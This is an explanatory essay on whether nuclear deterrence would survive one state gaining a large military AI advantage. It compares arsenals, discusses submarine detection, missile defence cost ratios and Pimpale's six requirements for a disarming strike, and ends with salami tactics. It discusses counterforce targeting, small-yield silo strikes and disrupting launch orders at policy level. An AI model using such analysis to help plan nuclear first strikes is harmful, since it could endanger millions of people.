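# Whether the threat of nuclear retaliation would still deter a state with a large military AI advantage

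## How deterrence by retaliation works and what an AI advantage would have to overcome

Deterrence by retaliation means preventing an attack by threatening to inflict more harm afterwards than the attacker could gain. Nuclear-armed states have relied on it against one another for about seventy years. The threat is ultimately against the attacker's cities, and a state can make it even if it cannot win a war or defend its own territory. A newer question is whether the threat would still restrain a state far ahead of its rivals in artificial intelligence (AI). The answer depends a good deal on the details of how the threat works.

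An attacker weighs what it would win against what it would lose. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of racing to build superintelligent AI, gives the example of an all-out war between the United States and China. The United States might ultimately win, but it is not willing to risk losing a major American city to do so.

The same fear limits what a stronger state can demand in peacetime. Nikita Lalwani, a former technology and national security official at the White House, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained the conventional theory in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Winter-Levy says contests between nuclear powers depend less on who has more weapons or money than on who will run the higher risk of nuclear war. He says the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet American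 leverage over Moscow does not extend to Russia's core interests. Within that limit, nuclear powers still compete, put pressure on each other and even run some risk of war.

### Why the surviving weapons matter more than the total

Deterrence by retaliation depends on a state's retaliatory force, meaning the nuclear weapons it could still use after absorbing an attack. Strategists call the ability to use them a second-strike capability. A small arsenal can deter better than a large one if more of its weapons would survive. Suppose one state keeps 1,000 warheads in silos whose positions its enemy knows, and a surprise attack destroys 99 per cent of them, leaving ten. Another state with only 60 warheads, all aboard a submarine that nobody can find, would still have all 60 after such an attack. When each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, the condition is called mutual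 assured destruction, and a first strike by either would be, in Lalwani's word, suicidal.

A state trying to escape that condition by force would need a disarming first strike (older name: a "splendid" first strike), an attack meant to destroy all, or nearly all, of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. Such a strike is the extreme case of counterforce, which means aiming at the enemy's weapons, while countervalue means aiming at its cities, people and industry. For example, firing a warhead at a missile silo in rural Montana is a counterforce strike, and firing it at Chicago is a countervalue strike. A disarming attack has to be counterforce because the rival may retaliate with any weapon that survives. The retaliation can be countervalue, which is much easier because cities are large and do not move.

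A state's damage threshold is the level of expected harm above which it will not attack. Official texts use the term "unacceptable damage", and the number of warheads needed to cause it is disputed. A state that cannot reduce the expected harm below its threshold may still want damage limitation, which means reducing the harm from a rival's retaliation without being able to prevent all of it.

States protect their retaliatory forces by hiding, moving or hardening them, or by launching them before they are destroyed. Submarines stay hidden underwater, and Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks. The United States has no such launchers today because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not accept nuclear missiles being driven around their cities. Silos can't be moved or easily hidden, and commercial satellite images show where many of them are. A state can harden its silos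 and can also adopt launch on warning, which means launching when sensors report incoming missiles, before any of them has landed.

China seems to be building that option. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) cites a Pentagon report that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2021 exercise in which a Chinese launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander skipped the standard evacuation and ordered his troops to fire on the spot. Nobody outside China knows whether that battalion had a nuclear role, and the same survey does not treat such drills as proof of a formal change in posture.

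### The present forces

The table shows six nuclear powers as of January 2026. Most of the data comes from Kristensen and Korda, who compile the estimates for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The split between Russian silos and trucks comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), and the Chinese split comes from adding up missile types. The warhead column leaves out retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. ICBM stands for intercontinental ballistic missile.

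| State | Warheads in stockpile | Of these, deployed | ICBM launchers in silos | Mobile ICBM launchers | Missile submarines | Nuclear bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 | 0 | 14 | 65 |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 126 | 198 | 13 | 60 |
| China | 620 | about 34 | 343 | 132 | 6 | 20 |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| France | 290 | 280 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 50 (fighter-bombers) |
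| North Korea | about 60 | none | not known | not known | none in service | none listed |

Total warhead counts are a poor guide to how many would survive an attack. Britain keeps one submarine at sea with about 40 warheads aboard, so a surprise attack on its bases would leave it with roughly 40 of its 225 warheads. China has more ICBM launchers than either the United States or Russia, but it stores nearly all its warheads apart from them. Kristensen and colleagues think China could still retaliate. They argue that an attack would more likely follow weeks of tension than come without warning, which would give crews time to fit the warheads, and that even a large nuclear adversary could not stop every missile because the launchers are in tunnels across vast mountain areas. This judgement is about present technology, and people who expect AI to make a first strike feasible dispute that it will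 continue to hold.

Launchers can also be empty or broken. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos in its three new desert fields, and American intelligence reported in 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that kept missiles from launching properly. An attacker that cannot tell a loaded silo from an empty one still has to hit both.

China's arsenal is growing faster than any other. The Pentagon's 2025 report to Congress puts it in the low 600s and forecasts more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the present figure only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos, and they note that some earlier American forecasts were badly wrong. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's count for that year was in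 the low 200s. They consider the current projection feasible but say it depends on how many silos China fills, how many warheads each missile carries and how much plutonium China can make.

The other arsenals are also becoming harder for outsiders to estimate. New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their deployed forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. A month later, President Macron announced that France would add warheads and stop disclosing how many it has.

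### Four ways retaliation could stop deterring

Lalwani lists three ways to undermine a rival's second strike: destroy the weapons, stop the order to use them, or intercept the missiles. A fourth possibility is that the attacker comes to tolerate the damage from retaliation.

To destroy the weapons, an attacker would have to find every submarine, truck and silo at about the same moment. Missing even one can leave the other country able to retaliate. Each of Russia's eight newest missile submarines carries 16 missiles with up to six warheads each, so one that escaped could fire as many as 96 warheads.

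An attacker could instead leave the weapons intact and prevent the people who control them from ordering a launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, headquarters, people and communication links that a state uses to detect an attack and to give and carry out a launch order. Analysts describe six stages in China's process between everyday readiness and a launch, ending in a formal order from the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body. If missile crews never receive that order, they would not fire unless they had authority to do so without it.

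Missile defence is the last way to stop retaliation, because it acts after launch. Its effectiveness depends heavily on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. If stopping a dollar's worth of missiles costs three dollars, the weaker state can restore its threat for a third of what the stronger state spends on defence.

A state could overcome deterrence without any new weapon if its government became willing to tolerate the damage from retaliation. The government might decide that the prize was worth losing several cities, or that a country run largely by machines could lose much of its population and still function. Either belief would raise the amount of damage needed to deter the state, and a retaliatory force that used to be large enough would no longer be sufficient.

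A little arithmetic shows how these fit together. Let *N* be the warheads a state owns, *s* the share that survives the first strike, *c* the share of the survivors whose crews receive a valid order, and *p* the share of the launched warheads that get past defences. The number that arrives is

*N* × *s* × *c* × *p*

and the threat deters as long as the attacker expects the harm from that number to exceed its damage threshold. Take an arsenal of 600, about China's size, with invented shares: a tenth survive, half of those get the order, half of those get through. Then 600 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15 warheads arrive. The attacker has done very well at every stage and may still lose fifteen cities.

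However, because the shares multiply, moderate success at several stages achieves as much as near-perfect success at one. A study of submarines alone, or of missile defence alone, will therefore understate what a combined attack could do. The shares are also not independent. A single failure at the top of the command system could reduce *c* to nearly zero for the whole force, while one overlooked submarine with standing orders could add dozens of warheads back to the retaliation. An attacker has to plan for that range of outcomes as well as the average.

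### What counts as a large AI advantage

Here, a large AI advantage means a lead in AI big enough to put a state years ahead of its rivals in designing, building and running military systems. A somewhat better model would not be enough. It is disputed whether a large AI advantage would give a state a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead that would let it impose its will on all other states, including nuclear powers.

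AI could help an attacker in two different ways that are often confused. One is by improving the sensors and software that militaries already have. In Winter-Levy's example of hunting submarines, software would look for signatures that human analysts miss. It would combine noisy readings from sonar, detectors that pick up the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and satellite radar that might see faint wakes on the surface. He doubts that this would work well enough against quiet boats in a loud ocean. However good the software is, it cannot find a signal that no sensor recorded.

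AI could also speed up military research and production as a whole, in which case present-day sensors would be no guide to future ones. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of ordinary progress. Before the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, submarine detection would be fifty years of ordinary progress beyond the level expected at the end of that boat's service life.

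This is a thought experiment, and the paper avoids predictions about timelines. It also concerns knowledge, and a state that knows how to build a better sensor must still build thousands of them and put them in the water. Ships, factories and test ranges would have to speed up too, which is why the definition includes production. But the example weakens the usual reassurance that every advance in detection meets a countermeasure, because a rival without comparable AI would be designing its countermeasures at the old pace. This could create a window of vulnerability, a period in which one side's retaliatory force can be destroyed because its countermeasures are not yet in place.

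Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligent AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it produced an extremely rapid leap in military capability and could also undermine nuclear deterrents. If the gains were gradual, other states would build their own systems and keep rough parity.

There are three competing views of the outcome. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect the threat of retaliation to still deter in most circumstances, because an attacker would have to be nearly certain of stopping every weapon while its rivals worked to make that harder. They allow that a very fast AI takeoff could change this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, expects that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", including nuclear-armed rivals. The third view is that the leading state could get its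 way even though the nuclear threat remains, by pressing its advantage in steps that never give the weaker state a good enough reason to start a war it would not survive.

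## The view that retaliation would still deter

Winter-Levy and Lalwani make the case for this view in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* They were responding to a claim by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and others that advanced AI could give one state complete control over its rivals. They accept that AI will make states richer and better armed, but they expect a state with an AI advantage to have limited leverage over nuclear-armed rivals, as the United States does over Russia. The American economy is almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States still struggles to get its way with North Korea. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy calls the record of using sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns against nuclear powers "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

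### Contests of resolve

The theory behind this view comes from the Cold War, mainly from the political scientist Robert Jervis and the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Jervis argued that no country could win an all-out nuclear war in either of two senses. In the stronger sense, a country wins if it ends the war better off than it began. In the weaker sense, it wins if it ends the war worse off than it began, but better off than if it had made the concessions that would have avoided the fighting. Britain and France won the Second World War only in the weaker sense, since submitting to the Nazis would have been worse.

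Jervis objected to comparing how much each side would suffer. A secret White House memorandum of 1972 had defined sufficient nuclear forces as those that would leave the United States in noticeably better shape than the Soviet Union after a war. He called this "remarkably apolitical" because it left out what the war was about. A state that lost 40 cities while its enemy lost 80 would have done better, but its government would still regret having fought. A state with superior AI would face the same problem if its advantage only made its losses smaller than its rival's.

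Jervis argued in an earlier article, *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*, that military superiority stopped guaranteeing victory once both sides' cities were exposed to a second strike. He made an exception for a state that acquired a first-strike capability, which a large AI advantage might supply. So his theory doesn't rule out AI overturning deterrence, though it sets a high bar for it. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026), a report from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, defends his conclusion against theorists who want the United States to seek a larger or more advanced arsenal than its rivals.

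John Mueller, another political scientist, thought the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to keep the long peace after 1945 without nuclear weapons. He compared conventional and nuclear war to jumping from the fifth floor and from the fiftieth. Jervis replied that conventional wars are sometimes short and do the winner little harm, as in Germany's campaigns of 1939–40 and Israel's 1967 war, and that without nuclear weapons states would keep looking for ways to repeat those successes. A military far ahead in AI might well expect a quick conventional victory, so deterring it would depend more on the nuclear threat than deterrence did in the Cold War.

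However, if nobody can win a nuclear war, a threat to start one is hard to believe. Schelling (1980) dealt with this problem in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. A state can take a smaller step that might lead to all-out war through misjudgement or loss of control, rather than threaten to start one on purpose. Its rival must then decide whether to live with the risk.

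Berlin was the standard case. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and Nikita Khrushchev began threatening its status in late 1958. Texas National Security Review's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later* recounts that the Western allies could have liberated it only by attacking much larger forces. Schelling thought it unwise for the United States to threaten a full-scale nuclear attack early on. An American division on the autobahn could not have beaten the Warsaw Pact, but it could have started a fight that neither government was sure it could stop.

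The side that cares more has the advantage in such a contest. Suppose all-out war would do each side 1,000 units of harm, and the two are quarrelling over an island worth 10 units to the stronger state and 50 to the weaker one. The stronger state should give way once the risk of war passes 1 per cent, because the expected harm then exceeds the 10 units the island is worth to it. The weaker state can accept a risk of up to 5 per cent, so if it creates a 3 per cent risk, the stronger state has good reason to back down.

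This calculation includes the harm the stronger state expects from retaliation, but not the size of its army. If that state could cut its losses in an all-out war from 1,000 to 100, it could accept up to a 10 per cent risk of such a war, and the weaker state would have to back down. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore concentrate on whether AI could reduce that harm.

Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, took this reasoning further. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, in The National Interest, quotes his argument that small conventional forces are equivalent to large ones because nobody can use large ones against a nuclear power. If he was right, even millions of AI-piloted drones would give one nuclear state little advantage over another.

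### The obstacles to a disarming strike

Winter-Levy argues that an attacker would have to succeed against every kind of target at once, and that the targets present different problems. Finding a truck mostly means searching through images and signals, which suits AI. A command bunker 700 metres down in solid rock can survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so finding it does not make it easier to destroy.

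The defender, meanwhile, needs very few of its weapons to survive. Winter-Levy says most academic theorists think an American attack that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would still be a disaster for the United States. A tenth of China's stockpile is 62 warheads. He acknowledges that the American government has long disagreed, holding that it is worthwhile to limit damage because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. He considers this a political question, since what counts as unacceptable damage depends on the stakes and on who is in charge.

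The defender can also make an attack harder without matching the attacker's technology. On land, it can put netting over roads, build dummy launchers and have its crews send fewer radio signals. It can also make its trucks faster. On open ground, doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area the attacker must search or bombard after a given time. At sea, the defender can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Against missile defences, it can add decoys that cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them.

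Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, thinks AI could help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his argument that AI may make deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine". His argument applies less to a state that is far behind in AI, which may lack the technology to produce convincing deceptions, though netting and dummy launchers don't require AI.

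An attacker also couldn't rehearse the full attack before carrying it out in a war. Its navy can practise following one submarine, but not destroying all of a rival's submarines. Malware meant for a rival's NC3 is just as hard to test, because an intrusion into the real network could look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to test it on a copy of the network, which could be no more accurate than the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded system.

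Even if the technical work succeeded, a national leader would have to act on it. Lalwani imagines officials telling the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might doubt that the system had identified every decoy. Even a president who believed it had might not be sure enough to order an attack involving hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what nuclear war looks like but have little idea how bad it would be to lose an AI race, so the danger of acting is much more vivid to them than the danger of waiting. He also notes that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union.

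He and Lalwani also argue, less convincingly, that technological dominance does not reliably produce political control, and point to the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan. In those wars, the United States was trying to decide how another country would be governed, against opponents who could keep fighting for decades. A state that had disarmed a nuclear rival might only want the rival to give up a disputed territory, and could threaten its cities without occupying anything.

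The argument depends on several premises that other analysts dispute. It assumes that detection will not improve faster than concealment, that launch orders will get through and that decoys and extra missiles will stay cheaper than defences. It also assumes that a handful of surviving warheads is enough to deter an attack, that a country run largely by AI would still fear for its people and that leaders will insist on near-certainty before attacking. Finally, it assumes that the weaker state will notice the danger early enough to respond.

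### What the winner of an AI race would gain

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure than Winter-Levy and Lalwani that deterrence will survive. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. Their main claim is that the country that builds AGI first will not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence remains intact, and that if AGI breaks deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins the race, because countries will take extreme risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

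They lean towards thinking that nuclear arsenals could prove quite resistant, partly because the technology is old and simple. The first nuclear weapons had no computers. Today's American weapons are not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly, although the systems that send launch orders might be vulnerable. They think the most common mistake about AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to imagine that it can do anything.

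They also describe what a frightened nuclear power might do. The United States could stop relying on the president alone to order a launch, so that killing one person would not delay retaliation. A state could build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless somebody regularly enters a code. A weaker state could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate that no missile defence could prevent. This last threat is doubtful, since nuclear winter models depend mainly on smoke from burning cities, and explosions at a remote site would produce far less of it.

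Even if deterrence holds, Goldstein and Salib expect the country with AGI to gain a great deal, because nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are high enough. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, since Americans did not care enough about the outcome to risk a Russian strike on their own country. A state with AGI could win many more wars of this kind. If China developed AGI first, the United States could still protect its own territory, but it could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

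Cold War strategists argued that the safer nuclear powers feel from all-out war, the freer they may feel to fight smaller wars. They called this the stability-instability paradox, and some blamed it for Soviet interventions in Africa. The threat of retaliation could therefore still protect a country's own territory while the country lost most of its influence abroad.

### Fast progress, arms races and accidents

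The interview's title ended with "probably" when 80,000 Hours posted it in March 2026, and the qualification is fair. Lalwani says that a very fast rise in AI capability "could really change the calculus on the nuclear deterrence question". Winter-Levy describes a race between how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage and how quickly the threatened states adapt. Even if AI improved very fast, he expects that armed forces would still need time to test new systems and rewrite their plans, and that physical limits would remain. Geist has argued that some of the problems may be impossible to compute even for extremely advanced AI, but Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

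Those who hold this view also concede that the world could become more dangerous even if deterrence survives. Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that states may react to what they think a rival's AI can do, even if they overestimate it. Many of the measures that protect a retaliatory force also make accidents more likely. Faster missile trucks are more likely to crash. Crews that avoid using their radios are harder to correct if something goes wrong. A government that lets junior officers launch, or removes steps from the launch procedure, is harder to disarm but more likely to fire by mistake. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry particularly about states with fewer resources and less experience handling nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan. More warheads and decoys would also be expensive and deepen mistrust between rivals.

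Jervis expected peace only if leaders were sensible, and he allowed that war could come through accident or loss of control. He also thought a state could rationally start a war it expected to lose if not fighting looked even worse. A government that believed it was about to lose its retaliatory force for good might reason that way.

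## The view that a large AI lead could disarm a nuclear rival

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that a large AI lead would bring "complete dominance". He thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would probably let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Better sensors would find missile trucks and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border unseen, then find and sabotage the nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He says this leaves aside completely new technologies, such as a way to switch off nuclear weapons from a distance.

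Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

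This argument is reasonable for conventional war but applies poorly to nuclear war. The coalition could easily bear the loss of 31 tanks, but no government could easily bear 31 warheads landing on its cities. His example of missile defence has the same problem. He says Israel and its allies stopped 99 per cent of 300 Iranian missiles, but the same rate against 300 nuclear missiles would still let three through.

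*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that a large AI lead could disarm a nuclear rival, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani set out to answer that claim. The paper distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its rivals although their nuclear deterrents still work, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it overturns the nuclear balance and has rivals at its mercy. A strategic monopoly is close to what others call a decisive strategic advantage. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure might give subnuclear dominance, as might new drones or devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. For a strategic monopoly, the paper suggests a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide, AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, elaborate deceptions that leave a rival unsure what is happening, and a missile defence that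 stops all retaliation. It also allows for weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

They don't estimate how likely any of these weapons is or explain how a state would build one. The deceptions could also help the other side, since Geist expects the same "fog of war machine" to protect hidden forces. But they argue more broadly that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, and showing that one weapon on the list won't work does not refute that argument. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise treats a "wonder weapon" that disables enemy command systems as a real possibility. Claims this general are almost impossible to test.

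### Pimpale's six requirements

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives a more specific argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) and in a much longer earlier essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* He doesn't assume superintelligence. He imagines AI that can do most office work and programming, at some point between 2032 and 2038, and he thinks only the United States or China could use it to attempt a disarming strike. The attacker would have to do six things at once:

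1. **Prevent launch on warning.** Submarines near the coast could fire missiles on low, flat paths that reach their targets in about ten minutes. He thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a launch.
2. **Find and destroy the submarines at sea.** He proposes radar and laser satellites to find them and underwater drones to follow them.
3. **Find and destroy the mobile launchers.** The same radar satellites could look for these.
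4. **Destroy every silo.** This takes almost a direct hit on each one.
5. **Intercept the missiles that survive.** He has in mind tens of thousands of interceptors already in orbit.
6. **Overcome the nuclear taboo.** This is the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all, partly because the fallout from even a perfect strike could kill millions.

He expects AI to make the most difference to submarines, missile defence and the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that more accurate missiles could weaken the taboo because they could destroy silos with smaller warheads, which would kill fewer people. A missile that typically lands within 50 metres of a silo could destroy it with a five-kiloton warhead, and one that lands within 10 to 15 metres would need only 0.3 kilotons. He cites a 1986 simulation in which fallout from an attack on American silos with 500-kiloton warheads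 killed between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. With very small warheads, he thinks the death toll of a disarming strike could fall to tens of thousands. That would weaken the humanitarian objection, but a leader might still balk at being the first since 1945 to use a nuclear weapon in war.

The attack would be easiest in peacetime and without warning, when mobile launchers would be in their garrisons and bombers on their airfields. The attacker would then have to find only a handful of submarines. The difficulty is political, because the attacker's leader would have to start a nuclear war when no crisis seemed to require one. Pimpale also describes an open approach, in which the leading state builds the whole system in public and the rival gives in without a fight. This could avoid any deaths, but the rival could watch the system being built and work on ways to defeat it.

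He mainly argues that cost, not physics, has kept all six requirements out of reach. Some historical evidence supports this. He reports that a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The admiral who commanded the Pacific Fleet at the time later said that the US Navy knew where the Soviet missile submarines were. So a rich state may have come close to meeting some of the requirements before, though the United States did not attack.

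But the claim is too sweeping. Money does not explain the nuclear taboo, and Pimpale's own longer essay accepts that several ways of detecting submarines have hard physical limits. The United States may also have too few warheads deployed. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated in 2006 that a first strike on Russia would need 2,890 warheads for 799 aim points, and the United States has 1,770 deployed today. Pimpale expects better accuracy to reduce the number needed.

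### How far costs would have to fall

The cost argument is strongest for missile defence. In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, a cost-exchange ratio of ten to one against the defence. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the leading state could counter each missile for a tenth of its price, and the rival could no longer restore its threat by building more missiles.

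To show that such a fall is possible, he looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They devote 28 to 48 per cent of their spending to research and development, and 21 to 22 per cent to sales and administration. He considers nearly all of the administration, and most of the research, to be intellectual work that AI could do. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes to producing what they sell, which mixes engineering with welding, assembly and bought-in parts.

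If AI made research and administration free, the company would still have its production costs, so the $10 million interceptor would cost between $3.1 million and $5.1 million. The table shows how much further costs would have to fall.

| Fall in the leader's costs | Price of an interceptor | Cost of cancelling $1 of missiles | Cut needed in production costs, if all else is free |
|---|---|---|---|
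| None | $10 million | $10 | – |
| Two- to threefold | $3.1–5.1 million | $3.10–5.10 | none |
| Tenfold | $1 million | $1 | 68–80% |
| Hundredfold | $100,000 | $0.10 | 97–98% |

Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware in general by a factor of ten. In his example, that would only bring the two sides level. Reversing the ratio as he describes would require a hundredfold fall, which would happen only if factory work and materials also became almost free.

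His partial answer is that the price of parts mostly pays for the supplier's intellectual work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Military products also require extra paperwork and staff with security clearances, whereas a government could clear an AI system once and then run as many copies as it liked. In the longer essay, he estimates that the price of an American ground-based interceptor could fall 23-fold, from $70 million to about $3 million. He thinks an efficient commercial firm could achieve a fourfold reduction without AI, so AI would account for only about a sixfold reduction.

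A leading state with a much bigger budget wouldn't need such a large reduction. If it could spend five times as much as its rival, it could keep up at a cost ratio of five to one, and free research and administration would reduce the ratio to roughly that level.

Other factors make the cost target harder to meet. Even at $100,000 each, interceptors would lose their cost advantage if the leader had to buy ten for every extra missile. It would need far more than ten in orbit, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth. AI would also save less on mass-produced interceptors, because design would be a smaller share of their cost than it is for Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend heavily on designing new rockets. The rival's costs may also fall. If it used older AI to make its missiles five times cheaper, the leader's interceptors would have to become 50 times cheaper to break even.

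### Why partial successes combine

Pimpale doesn't expect any part of the attack to work perfectly. The search might miss a submarine, a truck might be under cover when the satellite passes, or a silo might fire before the warhead arrives. He also thinks no plausible defence could stop an intact arsenal. But after a strike, the defence would only have to stop the missiles that were left, perhaps a few dozen, and the better it is, the more mistakes the attacker can make in the rest of the attack.

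If a state has 600 warheads, a strike that destroys 95 per cent of them leaves 30, enough to devastate the attacker. A missile defence that stops 90 per cent of the full arsenal lets through 60, which would also be devastating. Together, the strike and the defence reduce the retaliation to three warheads. If jamming and cyberattacks also delayed the launch order, and the attacker used the extra minutes to destroy half of the 30 surviving warheads, only one or two would arrive. To get the same result from the strike alone, the attacker would have to destroy 99.75 per cent of the arsenal.

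The defending government might also decide not to fire the weapons it has left. If most of its weapons are gone but its cities are still standing, retaliation would invite the attacker to destroy those cities, and Pimpale thinks a president in that position could rationally choose to negotiate. This gives the attacker a reason to spare the rival's leaders, so that they can surrender. But sparing them would rule out one way of delaying the launch order, which is killing the people who can issue it.

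Average outcomes understate the risk to the attacker, though. If one of Russia's newest submarines escaped with all 96 of its warheads, a defence that stopped 90 per cent would let about ten through. Failures can also combine. Pimpale says the preparations would take months and involve several branches of the armed forces, and a leak could lead the rival to send its submarines to sea and disperse its trucks. The attacker would then have more targets to find, less chance of surprise and more surviving missiles to intercept.

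### The argument from speed

Winter-Levy and Lalwani rely on the defender's ability to adapt. People who expect a large AI lead to defeat deterrence reply that defenders could adapt in the past because weapons improved slowly. Suppose the United States had had a full force of accurate intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union depended on bombers. It would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could build silos and missile submarines. In fact, the missiles took years to develop and deploy, and the Soviet Union used that time to build its own.

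Pimpale thinks a state with strong enough AI could learn to locate submarines within two to four years. A new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years, even if very advanced AI did most of the design. If both projects began on the same day, the defender's submarines could be exposed for one to five years. They would be exposed for longer if the defender had weak AI. This is the clearest case for a window of vulnerability, although it depends on detection working at all.

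The rival could respond faster on land, where Pimpale estimates that it could cover its roads with mesh and fabric in weeks or months. The leading state's missile defence would take three to five years to build and would be impossible to disguise. A rival that saw it being built could add weapons, raise its alert level or try to sabotage the leader's AI projects. Pimpale replies that the leader would find ways to counter these measures faster than the rival could invent new ones. That is plausible for software, but much less so for anything that factories have to build in large numbers.

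He shares some of this doubt. He says much of the knowledge needed for mass production is in the heads of factory workers and may be hard to automate, and that research will eventually have to wait for physical experiments however good the AI is. He also thinks current models are poor at reasoning about physical objects, though he blames a lack of suitable training data and expects AI companies to fix it. Armed forces would then have to put the new equipment to use. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's impact on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process", not on the technology.

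It is also unclear where a lead of several years would come from. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months and thinks it could easily reverse. He expects a larger gap to open if governments stop AI secrets from leaking and the leading country's AI helps to build its successors. Even then, he estimates the attacker would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead into a working first-strike capability. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress became fast enough, though he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress. Pimpale expects the cost reductions in the mid-2030s and accepts that a disarming strike may never become fully reliable.

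## The view that the leader could prevail while the nuclear threat still stands

A state with a large AI advantage may not need to disarm its nuclear rivals. With the subnuclear dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, it could win any dispute its rivals would not start a nuclear war over.

Prevailing while rivals can still retaliate would require much less from the technology than a disarming strike would. The leader would need better drones, cyberweapons and factories, and it could stop after any step that looked too dangerous. But it would also need to judge correctly how far it could push each rival.

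### Demands too small to fight over

In the earlier example, all-out war would do each side 1,000 units of harm. Suppose the weaker state values its allies, disputed territories and trade routes at 500 units altogether. If the leader demanded all of them at once, the weaker state could reasonably accept up to a 50 per cent risk of war rather than give in. If the leader instead used what strategists call salami tactics and made 20 demands worth 25 units each, the weaker state could justify only a 2.5 per cent risk over any one of them. It might give way every time and lose all 500 units.

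Splitting the large demand into 20 small ones works only if the weaker state judges each demand by itself. If it expects the other 19 to follow, 500 units are at stake in the first demand, and it should resist as hard as it would have resisted the single large one. The leader's risk also accumulates. If each demand carries a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of war over the series is about 18 per cent.

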